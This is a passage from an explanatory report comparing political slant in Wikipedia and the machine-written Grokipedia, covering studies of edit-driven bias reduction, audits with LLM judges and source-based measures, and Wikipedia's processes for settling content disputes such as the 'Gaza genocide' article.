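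Part of the effect of length may also come from the measure itself. A 300-word article may well contain none of the 1,000 phrases, in which case it scores as perfectly neutral. A longer article on the same subject will probably contain at least one. Greenstein and Zhu noted this possible artefact in 2012, and it is consistent with bias per word being no higher on Wikipedia. If it accounts for most of the effect, the square rule overstates how much extra revision a long article needs. Either way, a longer machine-written article has more sentences that could be slanted.

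The 2018 results held up when Greenstein and Zhu dropped very long articles and articles with a party phrase in the title. They also stayed much the same when the analysis used only the 638 phrases that a copy editor judged to have a substitute, which included "death tax" but not "Saddam Hussein". Results were also similar for a smaller set of 2,855 subjects already in Britannica's 2001 edition, whose editors could not have been reacting to Wikipedia.

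### Who does the revising

Bias was lower in articles with more contributors, but not in articles with more revisions per contributor. In the 2012 data, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of contributors went with about 18% less bias. With the number of contributors held constant, articles with more revisions were about 12% more biased. Greenstein and Zhu attribute this to edit wars, in which a few people keep undoing one another's changes. In the 2018 comparison, the number of revisions per contributor made no significant difference to bias.

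Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2016), in *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators*, explain the decline in slant with a simple model. An article's slant is the average of the opinions its contributors have added. One camp's opinions are spread evenly between −*D* and zero, the other's between zero and *R*, and nobody changes their mind. Where the average settles depends on who contributes next. In the right-hand column, *D* is 0.6 and *R* is 0.4.

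| Who edits next | Where the slant settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | (*R* − *D*) ÷ 2 | −0.1 |
| People who agree with the article's lean | −*D* ÷ 2 or *R* ÷ 2, depending on the first edit | −0.3 or +0.2 |
| People who disagree with it | 0 | 0 |

A large crowd therefore doesn't guarantee neutrality. Adding more editors at random only brings the article closer to the crowd's average view. The article becomes neutral if its slant attracts people who want to correct it.

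To see which pattern fits Wikipedia, Greenstein and colleagues analyzed 10.9 million edits by 2.9 million contributors to political articles. They scored each article's slant before and after every edit, and defined a contributor's slant as the average change in score across their edits. By this measure 92.6% of contributors had no slant, mostly because their edits did not touch any of the phrases used for scoring. The rest were on average 8% more likely to edit an article that leaned the other way than one that leaned their own way.

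The 8% may be too high, because the measure can count neutral edits as partisan. Suppose an article's only party phrase is "estate tax", used three times in one paragraph. Anyone who cuts that paragraph, even because it is badly written, moves the score to the right and so counts as a Republican-leaning contributor drawn to a Democratic-leaning article. A vandal who blanks the page is counted the same way. The larger studies of slant have no easy way to separate such edits from political ones.

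Greenstein and colleagues also found that contributors' edits became less slanted with experience, but by only 0.0002 a year on average. More than 70% of contributors whose edits leaned to one side in the first half of their time on Wikipedia were neutral in the second half. This may not reflect a real change in those contributors, because many of them could have used a phrase associated with one party once by chance and not again.

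A later version of the study, *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* (2021), separated the two possible causes of the decline in slant. Slanted contributors may tone down their own edits, or they may contribute less while others take their place. The second is a composition effect, a change in the average that comes from who takes part. For example, four editors with slants of −0.6, −0.4, 0 and 0.2 have an average of −0.2. If the first leaves and an editor with a slant of 0.2 joins, the average becomes zero, even though none of the remaining editors changed their views.

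Greenstein, Gu and Zhu found that changes in who took part accounted for 80% to 90% of the shift toward more moderate content. Meeting extreme contributors from the other side seemed to be important both in driving people away and in changing the views of those who stayed. The researchers cautiously advise managers who want balanced content to let the most biased contributors go, if more moderate people can replace them.

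The three studies describe different things, which is why revision seems to do little in the 2012 study, something in 2018, and a good deal in 2021. The 2012 study explains the average over the whole collection, which moved because new articles diluted the old ones. The 2018 study compares individual articles and finds that revision is associated with a small reduction in bias, much the same as the "weak tendency" of 2012. The 2021 study explains where the moderation in contributors' edits came from, and its 80% to 90% is a share of that moderation, not of the fall in the collection's average. In all three, the change came mostly from new material and new people, and little of it came from persuasion.

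### Politically mixed teams

If neutrality depends on having people who disagree, articles with politically mixed editors should be better. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) tested this on about 233,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. The final version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019, covers more than 600,000 editors, according to the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*.

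Wikipedia doesn't record its editors' politics, so Shi and colleagues estimated them from what each person edited. They counted how many bytes of text each editor had added to all the articles in Wikipedia's categories for American conservatism and for American liberalism. From these counts they gave each editor a score from −1 (only liberal subjects) to +1 (only conservative ones). Editors who had added little text scored close to zero, so one small edit couldn't produce an extreme score. The researchers then defined a team's polarisation as the variance of its members' scores, which is 0 if they all have the same score and 1 if half are at each extreme.

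This is a rough guide to a person's politics, because a liberal might spend years adding criticism to articles about conservatives. It also seems to conflict with Greenstein and colleagues' finding that editors seek out articles that lean the other way, but a conservative who edits articles about conservatism because they object to the wording would fit both findings. To check their scores, Shi and colleagues invited 500 editors to take a survey. They received 118 replies, more than half of them from outside the United States, and could use only 28 for the comparison. The scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the parties these 28 people named, so they give some information about politics, but not much about any one editor.

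The researchers measured quality with a program that Wikimedia staff had trained to predict Wikipedia's own six grades, from "stub" to "featured article". It predicts the exact grade 63% of the time and is within one grade 91% of the time. After allowing for an article's length, its number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience, more polarised teams had better articles in all three fields. Each additional unit of polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for politics, 2.1 for social issues and 1.8 for science.

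The odds multiply by 19 only when variance rises by one unit, which is the whole distance between a team with identical scores and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of that size multiplies the odds by about 1.12 (19 to the power of 0.04), a real but small advantage.

Shi and colleagues also measured quality, not neutrality. Wikipedia gives higher grades to thorough, well-organised, well-referenced articles, and length predicted the grade far better than the editors' politics did. A mixed team could produce a longer, better-sourced article with the same slant as before. The nearest evidence on slant is that teams whose average political score was far from zero in either direction had lower-quality articles.

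Mixed teams behaved differently on talk pages. Compared with the least polarised third of teams, the most polarised third discussed a 5.6% narrower range of subjects but used a 23.4% wider range of words. They were arguing about a few contested points in competing terms. They also wrote more and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially NPOV and the ban on original research. A program that detects toxic comments rated their discussions as less abusive. Survey respondents described the opposite case, in which a lone editor tried to correct an article guarded by a like-minded group. These disputes were more bitter and often ended with somebody banned.

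One respondent described an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality, but conceded that it had improved the article. Another said that editors had settled a dispute about the word "refugee" with legal arguments that would convince an impartial observer. Rules give editors a way to resolve such disputes. Without them, a politically mixed team might just fight more.

Shi and colleagues caution that randomly assigned mixed teams might do no better than uniform ones, because editors chose their own articles and people willing to work with opponents may be better editors in other ways. There is a little evidence from other languages. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, reports the view that the Serbian edition benefits from having editors with opposing politics, and links it to Shi and colleagues' results.

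### One model, many revisions

All of this evidence concerns people, so applying it to machine-written encyclopedias is an inference. Wikipedia's political articles moved towards the middle because new articles leaned the other way, new contributors replaced the most slanted ones and, to a much smaller extent, contributors became more moderate. When a single model revises its own encyclopedia, the contributor stays the same and its slant doesn't change between passes. Its new articles are also likely to lean the same way as its old ones, so they wouldn't offset the slant of the collection.

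When a language model makes every edit, all the edits in the crowd model come from the same narrow range of opinion. If the language model's lean is −0.1, the article settles near −0.1 however many times it is revised. More revisions average out random variation between drafts, but they don't correct an error that all the drafts share. In the Wikipedia data, too, more revisions by the same number of people were not associated with less bias.

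There are three good objections. First, a model may start out closer to neutral than the volunteers of 2002 did. If so, one pass could do as much as years of human revision, and it wouldn't matter that later passes add nothing. Second, each pass can bring in new sources or readers' complaints, which lets other people influence the text, although the model still decides which of them to heed. Third, operators replace their models. But a new model replaces every contributor at once, and it may move all the articles in the same direction, with no earlier contributors left to object.

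Using several models would be closer to Wikipedia's mixture of people. Models can differ in how strict they are, as GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Medium did in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, but that doesn't give them opposing points of view, and they may still share the leanings that matter most. Telling models to play opposing editors is another option, though an assigned opinion may not produce the same objections as a real one.

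An experiment could settle much of this. Three groups would each put copies of the same few hundred political articles of known slant, some leaning each way, through 20 rounds of revision. In the first group, one model would make every revision from the same sources. In the second, several models would take turns, and in the third, one model would receive new sources each round. If the inference is right, the first group's articles will stop improving after a round or two, when they reach the model's own slant, while those in at least one other group will keep changing. Scoring would need something better than the 2005 phrase list, because a model can replace "death tax" with "estate tax" throughout an article without changing how much space each side gets. The experimenters should also recheck the citations after every round. GPT-4 changed far more words per sentence than Wikipedia's editors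 did, so after 20 rounds a sentence may no longer match its cited source.

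## How slanted machine-written encyclopedia articles are

If repeated revision doesn't remove a model's lean, the size of the lean matters more than how often the model revises. Researchers have measured Grokipedia's lean by using LLM judges, by checking the politics of the news sites its articles cite, and by classifying single sentences with a program. In most of the results, Grokipedia's political articles are to the right of Wikipedia's, but how far depends on the measure.

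### The Ghent audit

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) of Ghent University compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries, all of whom had served in a government between 2016 and 2023. They collected the articles in March 2026, when Grokipedia was at version 0.2.

The researchers needed to classify each politician's views without asking a language model, because the model's own bias would then help define the categories. They used V-Party, a dataset in which experts score political parties, and gave each politician their party's scores on nine dimensions: economic left-right position, immigration, LGBT equality, women's equality at work, cultural inclusiveness, religion in politics, populism, commitment to democratic norms, and clientelism, the practice of handing out benefits to win votes. Politicians who break with their party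 get the wrong scores, but these errors should add more noise than bias to the results.

Four models then read every article in full and chose one of five labels, from strongly biased against the person (−2) to strongly biased in the person's favour (+2). The prompt's definition of neutrality was modelled on NPOV and included presenting significant viewpoints proportionally and not stating contested assertions as facts. "Biased" in this audit therefore means favourable or hostile to the person, regardless of party.

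On average, the judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Biased articles on both sites were more often flattering than hostile, especially on Grokipedia.

| Judge | Neutral, Grokipedia | Neutral, Wikipedia | Strongly biased, Grokipedia | Strongly biased, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
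| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% | 4.4% | 2.4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. A "somewhat biased" rating counts as 1 and a "strongly biased" rating as 2, so subtracting the share of articles a judge rated biased at all from the average size of its ratings gives the share it rated strongly biased.

All four judges rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, including Grok, whose maker publishes Grokipedia. Grok's result is striking but weak, because its ratings showed the smallest gap of the four and it put slightly more of Wikipedia's articles than Grokipedia's in the strongest bias category.

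### Which politicians each encyclopedia favours

For each politician and judge, Vlahos and colleagues subtracted the Grokipedia rating from the Wikipedia rating. They then ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes, on the nine party scores. Leaving out the five dimensions with no clear effect, the result was

gap = −0.165 − 0.226 × (economically right-wing) + 0.172 × (for LGBT equality) − 0.081 × (for democratic norms) + 0.055 × (for women's equality at work)

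Each party score is in standard deviations from the average. A negative gap means that Grokipedia's coverage is more favorable. Separate regressions for the two sites show where the gap comes from.

| Party's position, one standard deviation higher | Effect on Grokipedia's rating | Effect on Wikipedia's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Economically right-wing | +0.221 | none clear |
| Committed to democratic norms | +0.119 | none clear |
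| For LGBT equality | −0.095 | +0.077 |
| Against populism | −0.066 | none clear |
| For women's equality at work | −0.050 | none clear |
| Culturally inclusive | −0.047 | none clear |
| Open to immigration | none clear | +0.036 |

Averaged over the judges, a politician from a party that is average on every dimension scores about +0.19 on Grokipedia and +0.03 on Wikipedia. If the party is instead one standard deviation to the economic right, the scores are about +0.42 and +0.02. If it is the same distance to the left, they are −0.03 and +0.03. Grokipedia therefore treats the economic left about as neutrally as Wikipedia does, and the economic right more favorably. The difference is less than half a step on the scale, so it would not be visible in many individual articles.

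Wikipedia's ratings hardly changed with a party's economic position but were slightly more favorable to politicians from socially liberal parties. This gives some support to critics who call the site left-wing across the board, though the economic result counts against them.

The prompt defined neutrality in Wikipedia's own terms, which could have influenced the ratings. To test this, Vlahos and colleagues deleted the definition and had the judges rate 100 random pairs of articles again. The judges gave the same label 86% of the time, and the same direction (for, against or neutral) 94% of the time. Some of the changes may be random, because nobody checked how often the judges give the same answer when the prompt stays the same.

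The test addresses the wording of the prompt, but it can't rule out that all four models learned what an encyclopedia should sound like from Wikipedia, which is in most training data. If they did, they would tend to rate Wikipedia's tone as neutral with or without a definition. Human raters from both political camps could settle this, but the audit had none.

### An LLM judge as a neutrality gate

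An operator could publish an article only if an LLM judge calls it neutral, but the number of rejections would depend heavily on the judge. Claude called 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, so Claude would have rejected more than five times as many. Claude would have sent back 1,182 of the 1,394 Grokipedia articles for rewriting, compared with 221 for DeepSeek. Claude would also have rejected 910 of the Wikipedia articles.

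The judges differed mostly in strictness. All four ratings were within one step of each other for 88% of articles but identical for only 24%. The panel's Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.403. The shares of Grokipedia's articles that the judges rated strongly biased were much closer, ranging from 4% to 10%. A rule that blocked only articles rated strongly biased would reject a similar number whichever judge applied it, though not necessarily the same ones.

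However, such a gate would miss most of the slant in the regression results. An average slant of 0.4 in favour of right-wing politicians is too small to make a typical article fail, and it only shows up when somebody compares hundreds of articles. So an operator needs to audit the whole collection regularly as well as check each article.

Using the drafting model as its own judge is even riskier. *Clash of Languages*, a 2026 audit of three LLM judges of political even-handedness, found that a Cohere model rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other judges did. Grok did not show this self-preference in the Ghent audit, but a gate with Grok as the judge would have passed 66% of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 15% for Claude.

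*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which tested judges of chatbot safety, warns that using several judges doesn't guarantee reliability and that raw agreement is misleading when one answer dominates. The same warning applies to judging neutrality. If DeepSeek and Mistral had assigned their "neutral" labels at random, they would still have agreed on "neutral" for about 72% of articles.

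LLM judges have had better results on narrower tasks. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three LLM judges of political stance agreed with one another about as well as three human annotators did (0.79 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports that, in spotting historical revisionism, the judges' majority matched the human majority at 0.724, while individual humans matched each other at 0.560. That test covered only 30 responses, and part of the gap arises because majorities are steadier than individuals. Both tasks are also easier than deciding whether a 6,500-word biography is fair.

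A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. A company that validates its neutrality judge against paid online raters may therefore learn little about whether the judge would agree with experienced Wikipedia editors.

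### The politics of the cited news sites

Researchers can measure an article's slant from its citations without having anyone judge the text. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) of Trinity College Dublin started with the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles and found usable Grokipedia versions of 17,790. They scored each cited news outlet from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and averaged the scores in each article, counting an outlet each time it was cited. The shift for a pair of articles is Grokipedia's average minus Wikipedia's. The final version of the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

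The article pairs fell into two groups. In one, Grokipedia stayed close to Wikipedia's text and cited sources with similar politics. In the other, which made up about 66% of the articles, Grokipedia rewrote the text extensively, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). The rewritten articles moved to the right on average, although even in this group both encyclopedias still cited mostly left-leaning news.

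The first version of Yasseri and Mohammadi's paper found the strongest rightward shifts in sources in articles on religion, history, languages and business. Trinity's account of the final version lists religion, history, literature and art. Only religion and history are on both lists, so those two findings are the safest to rely on. Articles on politics were among the least similar to Wikipedia's, but their sources did not shift the most.

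An outlet's score depends on who shares its stories on social media, as Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources*. The score is a crude measure because it doesn't reflect what the cited story says or whether the article cites that story to rebut it.

### More sources, or fewer?

Yasseri and Mohammadi also counted 20.8 references per 1,000 words on Grokipedia and 35.0 on Wikipedia. This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found that Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia.

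The findings differ partly because sources can be counted per article or per 1,000 words. An article with twice the citations and three times the text has more sources but a third fewer per 1,000 words. The samples also differ. Grokipedia's articles in the Trinity study averaged 7,662 words and Wikipedia's 6,280, so the densities imply roughly 160 references per article on Grokipedia and 220 on Wikipedia. Grokipedia had fewer references by both measures, as it did in Mehdizadeh and colleagues' sample. Both samples came from heavily edited subjects, while Triedman and Mantzarlis covered nearly all of Grokipedia.

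Both findings can therefore be true. The one about heavily edited articles matters more for checking slant, because readers most need a source beside each sentence when the subject is contested.

### Similar stories, more praise

A biased article could also tell a story with different heroes and villains. Hadad, Loru and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome tested this in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), using 395 popular pages about American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They had a program split each sentence into who did what to whom and mark each relation as supportive, hostile or neutral. "Kelly credited Trump", for instance, becomes a supportive link from Mark Kelly to Donald Trump. The two encyclopedias' networks of links were very similar. For more than 75% of the prominent actors, the balance of support and hostility hardly differed.

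Hadad and colleagues then had a small language model label each sentence in the articles' opening sections for praise and for a focus on conflict. The two sites' scores were moderately correlated, and the correlation was weakest in American politics. In that area, Grokipedia had more praise and less focus on conflict in a set of pages that included those on Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio and Project 2025.

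The paper's measurements don't support its introduction's description of this as "more conflict-oriented and moralized framing". The paper didn't measure moralising, and the emphasis on conflict went down on the American politics pages that stood out. "More flattering to some Republicans" would be closer to the data.

Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed the reverse for two politicians on the left, Keir Starmer and Pramila Jayapal, whose Grokipedia entries gave alleged controversies more prominence than Wikipedia's did. They picked these two because the Grokipedia and Wikipedia entries were very different, so the examples can't show how common this is.

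### Biographies in a supporter's voice

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) offer another explanation for the flattery. They compared biographies of American politicians using a classifier that estimates the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that they support liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

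In February 2026, 89% of 572 biographies of Republicans leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. Of 590 biographies of Democrats, 53% leaned further right, and the average shift was 0.001. Across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, most of them not of American politicians, the average shift was 0.002.

The Democratic average hides movement in both directions. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos had a left–right score based on their votes, which owes nothing to either encyclopedia. The shift in lean was

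shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × (voting score)

The biography of a politician with a voting score of about −0.3, a fairly moderate Democrat, does not shift. Biographies move left by about 0.05 at a score of −0.5 and right by 0.18 at +0.5. Grokipedia's lean rises with the voting score about twice as steeply as Wikipedia's. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They found no sign that it favours Musk's allies. Biographies of Republicans whose races had money from Musk's political action committee shifted by 0.172, and those of comparable Republicans shifted by 0.156.

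The pattern resembles the Ghent result, where economically right-wing politicians gained and left-wing ones stayed near zero. But if Grokipedia described every politician as a supporter would, it should also have been kinder to socially liberal politicians, and the Ghent judges found the opposite. The two teams measured different things, and a biography can describe somebody's liberal positions at length while criticising them.

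The classifier can't distinguish an article that takes a side from one that describes a position. Wikipedia reports in a neutral tone that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion ban, and the classifier gave that sentence an almost zero probability of having a conservative author. Grokipedia's sentence opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and its probability was almost one. The added phrase changes the framing, but it may also be a fair description of DeWine.

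### What each measure catches

The phrase counts that showed Wikipedia's slant falling belong beside these newer measures, because each has different blind spots.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Party phrases | Partisan vocabulary, counted the same way every time | Praise or blame in ordinary words, and politics outside America |
| Cited news sites | A change in where the information comes from | How the article uses a source, and sources without a score, such as most books and journals |
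| Sentence classifier | Small changes in framing, added up over many sentences | The difference between describing a view and holding it |
| LLM judge | The tone and balance of a whole article, in any country | Whatever the judge itself takes for normal, and leans too small to change a label |

Grokipedia's entry on media bias in the United States, which Triedman and Mantzarlis quote, defines the subject as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in the mainstream press. Checking the entry against a list of congressional phrases from 2005 would probably miss this framing. Checking its sources might also miss it if the entry cited respectable newspapers. A classifier or a judge ought to catch it.

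All four measures assess due weight poorly. The Ghent prompt included proportionality, but a judge could notice a missing court conviction only if it already knew about the conviction.

### Measuring the same articles again

Most of these figures describe a version of Grokipedia that xAI has since replaced. Triedman and Mantzarlis, Yasseri and Mohammadi, and Hadad and colleagues all used copies of version 0.1 from its first weeks. In the Ghent sample, the average Grokipedia article shrank from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. Longer articles were more biased in Greenstein and Zhu's Wikipedia data, so the shorter Grokipedia articles in version 0.2 may be less slanted.

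A single snapshot also can't show whether slant falls as a model revises its articles. *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions* (Batzdorfer and Tölkes, 2026) compared articles on 1,387 American and German cities in October and December 2025, before and after a Grokipedia update. It compared each city with itself, which controlled for fixed features such as location. Overall, Grokipedia's articles moved closer to Wikipedia's in meaning, but where an article's content on refugees and asylum increased, the Grokipedia and Wikipedia versions tended to move apart. The study measured distance in meaning rather than slant, so an article could move closer to Wikipedia's and still be as slanted as before.

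Koch and Posztos measured lean twice, in February and November 2026. In November, articles on the same Republicans had an average shift of 0.125 and articles on the same Democrats 0.000, almost exactly as in February, despite an apparent partial rewrite in March. This is the best evidence so far that a machine-written encyclopedia's lean persists, but it is a weak test of whether revision changes that lean, because the site stopped updating for about five of those nine months. The averages could also have stayed steady while individual articles moved in opposite directions.

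A study that could answer the question would work roughly like this:

1. Draw about 1,000 political articles at random before measuring anything. If the researchers chose the most slanted ones, many would look better the second time through chance alone.
2. Save each article and its Wikipedia counterpart every month for two years, and again after each change of model.
3. Score all the versions together at the end, in random order and without site names or dates, using fixed versions of the judges. Otherwise an upgrade to a judge will look like a change in the encyclopedia.
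4. Have each judge rate every version several times, to learn how much the scores vary when the text does not. People from both political camps should rate a sample.
5. Report slant and bias separately, and keep new articles apart from old ones, since new articles did most of the work on Wikipedia.

The researchers would then subtract the change in Wikipedia's bias from the change in Grokipedia's. This would remove much of the effect of outside events, such as a scandal that makes both biographies of a person more negative. They would also need a log of what prompted each revision, whether a new source, a reader's complaint or a new model. If heavily revised articles improved no more than those Grok did not revise, any improvement would have to come from something other than revision.

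Grokipedia's text did not change during its pause from April to September 2026, so comparing the scores of two copies from those months would test the instruments. Any difference would have to come from the measurement.

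## Settling disputes over content

A slant score can show that an article leans, but not what a disputed sentence should say instead. Wikipedia's editors settle that by arguing, and bring in more editors when an argument stalls. Nobody on English Wikipedia, including the elected committee at the top of the system, has the job of ruling on what an article says. An operator who appoints a model to rule on content is creating a role that Wikipedia has managed without since 2003.

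### From the first revert to arbitration

Most disputes start when somebody changes a sentence and somebody else reverts the change. The two then discuss it on the talk page. If they start an edit war instead, administrators can block them. No editor may revert the same page more than three times in 24 hours. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, a fourth revert just after the 24 hours usually counts as edit warring too, but reverting vandalism doesn't count. The longest edit war that researchers found in a 2020 study had 105 reverts by 20 users, over the biography of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk.

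Wikipedia's dispute resolution page lists several places where editors who remain stuck can ask for help. Almost all of them require proof that the two sides have already talked. Arguing through the short notes that editors attach to their changes doesn't count.

| Step | Who may act | What they decide | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, revert, discuss | Almost anyone | The wording, between themselves | No deadline |
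| Third opinion | One volunteer with no history in the dispute | Nothing binding | The request lapses after six days without a volunteer, and editors may list it once more |
| Subject noticeboards | Any interested editor | How a policy applies, such as whether a source is reliable | No deadline |
| Dispute resolution noticeboard | Volunteers who steer the discussion | Nothing binding | No deadline |
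| Request for comment | Any editor | What the article should say, by consensus | A bot removes the notice after 30 days |
| Closure | An editor who took no part, usually an experienced one | What the participants agreed on | No deadline, and it may never happen |
| Arbitration | The elected Arbitration Committee | Whether editors misbehaved, and the penalty | Usually weeks or months |

A third opinion suits a dispute between two editors. According to Wikipedia's third opinion page, the editor who asks for one should describe the dispute so neutrally that either side could have written the request. A volunteer then gives a view with reasons, normally without editing the article, and both editors are free to ignore it.

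The dispute resolution noticeboard handles larger quarrels, though its volunteers have no special powers, according to Wikipedia's *Dispute resolution noticeboard/FAQ*. Its record is poor, with 237 of 2,520 cases up to mid-2020 ending in a resolution and 149 in failure. The other 85% closed without a result, often because the editors hadn't yet tried the earlier steps.

### Why there is no court for content

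Editors may request arbitration only when "the dispute is not over the content of an article". In a dispute over the abortion article, for example, the Arbitration Committee can ban an editor who insults opponents or repeatedly reverts their edits, but it will not choose between two versions of the opening paragraph.

Jimmy Wales settled all major disputes on Wikipedia until late 2003, then handed the work to two committees, one for mediation and one for arbitration, according to The Signpost (2012), a newspaper run by Wikipedia's volunteers. The mediation committee closed in 2018 because hardly anyone was using it.

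In 2005 an arbitrator with the username Raul654 proposed a third body, a Content Committee. It would issue a binding decision when two camps could not agree on an article, and the Arbitration Committee would hear appeals. The Signpost's *Content arbitration* (2005) reports that one argument for the proposal was that some misconduct cases were already essentially disputes over content. Other editors suggested a narrower body that would judge only whether the sources for a disputed statement were adequate.

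One critic replied that talk pages could handle most questions of fact and that the other kinds of dispute were the hard ones. Another, Tony Sidaway, doubted that any procedure would help. He argued that on some subjects no wording is neutral enough to satisfy all the major parties, so no stable article is possible.

English Wikipedia has no such committee today. The small Chuvash-language edition, which has two administrators, does let its arbitration committee handle content disputes, so separating content from conduct is optional. The 2005 debate is still a good guide to what a model could take over. Some editors wanted the committee only to check whether sources back statements, and programs can already do much of that. The critics worried about disputes in which every statement has a source and the parties still disagree.

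Rulings on conduct also affect content indirectly. When the committee bans an editor, the average opinion of the article's remaining contributors changes. Similar changes in the mix of contributors moderated Wikipedia's political articles. Bans may also fall more heavily on one side. Researchers who analysed 5,414 editor profiles found that the camps whose views survived on contentious articles were more likely to ban their opponents, cite policy and control the references, using rules meant to protect balance to their own advantage.

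### How often requests for comment work

Requests for comment are the main formal way to settle a content dispute. As of 2024, editors start about two a day, down from about three before 2021, and a typical one draws five to 20 people, according to Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/FAQ*. A few draw several hundred, and some draw nobody.

Researchers from MIT, the University of Michigan and the Wikimedia Foundation gathered about 7,000 requests from 2011 to 2017 and interviewed ten of the editors who close them most often. (The dataset, which Im (2018) published as *rfc.sql*, contains 7,316.) They presented the results in 2018. MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* gives the main figures:

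| Outcome | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor closed it with a written summary | About 57% |
| Participants agreed so clearly that nobody needed to close it | About 10% |
| It went stale, with no resolution of either kind | About 33% |

The procedure failed to settle a third of the disputes. Some requests for comment began with a muddled or deliberately biased question. In others, the participants bickered until the thread was too long for anyone to want to read, or the subject was too obscure to attract outsiders. There were also too few closers, because reading a long quarrel and summarising it fairly is unpaid, thankless work. A stale request usually leaves the article as it was, which favours whoever wrote the existing text.

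The researchers also trained a program to predict, a week into a discussion, whether it would go stale. It was right 75% of the time, but always predicting a resolution would have been right about 67% of the time.

Besides making predictions, a language model could close discussions. It could read even a 40,000-word thread, and about 2,300 requests in the sample had no closer. Closing is also the only kind of ruling by a model that would have a counterpart on Wikipedia, because a closer judges the discussion and not the subject. A model would be doing a closer's existing job if it read what 15 editors argued and reported which arguments had policy behind them. If it instead read the sources and decided which side was right, that would be a supervote had an editor done it, meaning a closure that imposes the closer's own view.

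### The "Gaza genocide" article

Wikipedia's article on whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza went through most of these steps. In July 2024, after a formal discussion, editors changed its title from one beginning with "Allegations" to "Gaza genocide". In January 2025 the Arbitration Committee barred several editors from the whole Israeli–Palestinian subject for their behaviour, but did not rule on what any article should say.

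Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) reported that by the autumn of 2025 the "Gaza genocide" article described, in Wikipedia's own voice, Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people". According to The Verge's *Wikipedia co-founder joins editing conflict over the Gaza genocide page*, the article based its claim of genocide on sources including United Nations investigations, the International Association of Genocide Scholars and several human rights groups. An editor locked the page on 28 October after further disputes. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) first reported that Wales had locked it, but Al Jazeera later issued a correction.

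Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales had told CNN that the site's "Gaza genocide" article was one of its worst in a long time. On 2 November he wrote on the talk page that the article needed "immediate attention" because it stated a highly contested claim as fact. He wanted it to open instead by reporting that governments, NGOs and legal bodies "have described or rejected the characterization", according to Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias*. Gizmodo, by contrast, described the article as deeply sourced.

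Co-founder Jimmy Wales's post carried no formal authority. A Wikimedia Foundation spokesperson told The Verge that Wales often comments on articles and was speaking in a personal capacity. His opinion would have decided the matter in early 2003, but in 2025 it was one more argument on a talk page. Newspapers did report it, however, which gave him influence that other editors lack.

Both sides could appeal to the neutrality policy. Wales relied on the rule that Wikipedia doesn't state seriously contested assertions as facts. Defenders of the text could reply that due weight depends on prominence in reliable sources, and that a government's denial is not scholarship. The answer depends largely on which sources count. If statements by governments count as evidence that a claim is seriously contested, this one plainly is. If only UN investigators, genocide scholars and human rights organisations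 count, there is much less opposition to report. As with views A and B earlier, someone has to choose the pool of sources before the weight of each view can be calculated.

A model could rule in seconds, but it would have to make the same choice, and that choice would mostly determine its ruling. Editors make the choice on the talk page, where opponents can see it, challenge it and reopen it later.

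### Models that argue with one another

An operator could try to reproduce the argument between editors by giving several model agents opposing views of a disputed sentence, letting them argue, and having another model decide. This would work only if good arguments, but not bad ones, changed the agents' positions.

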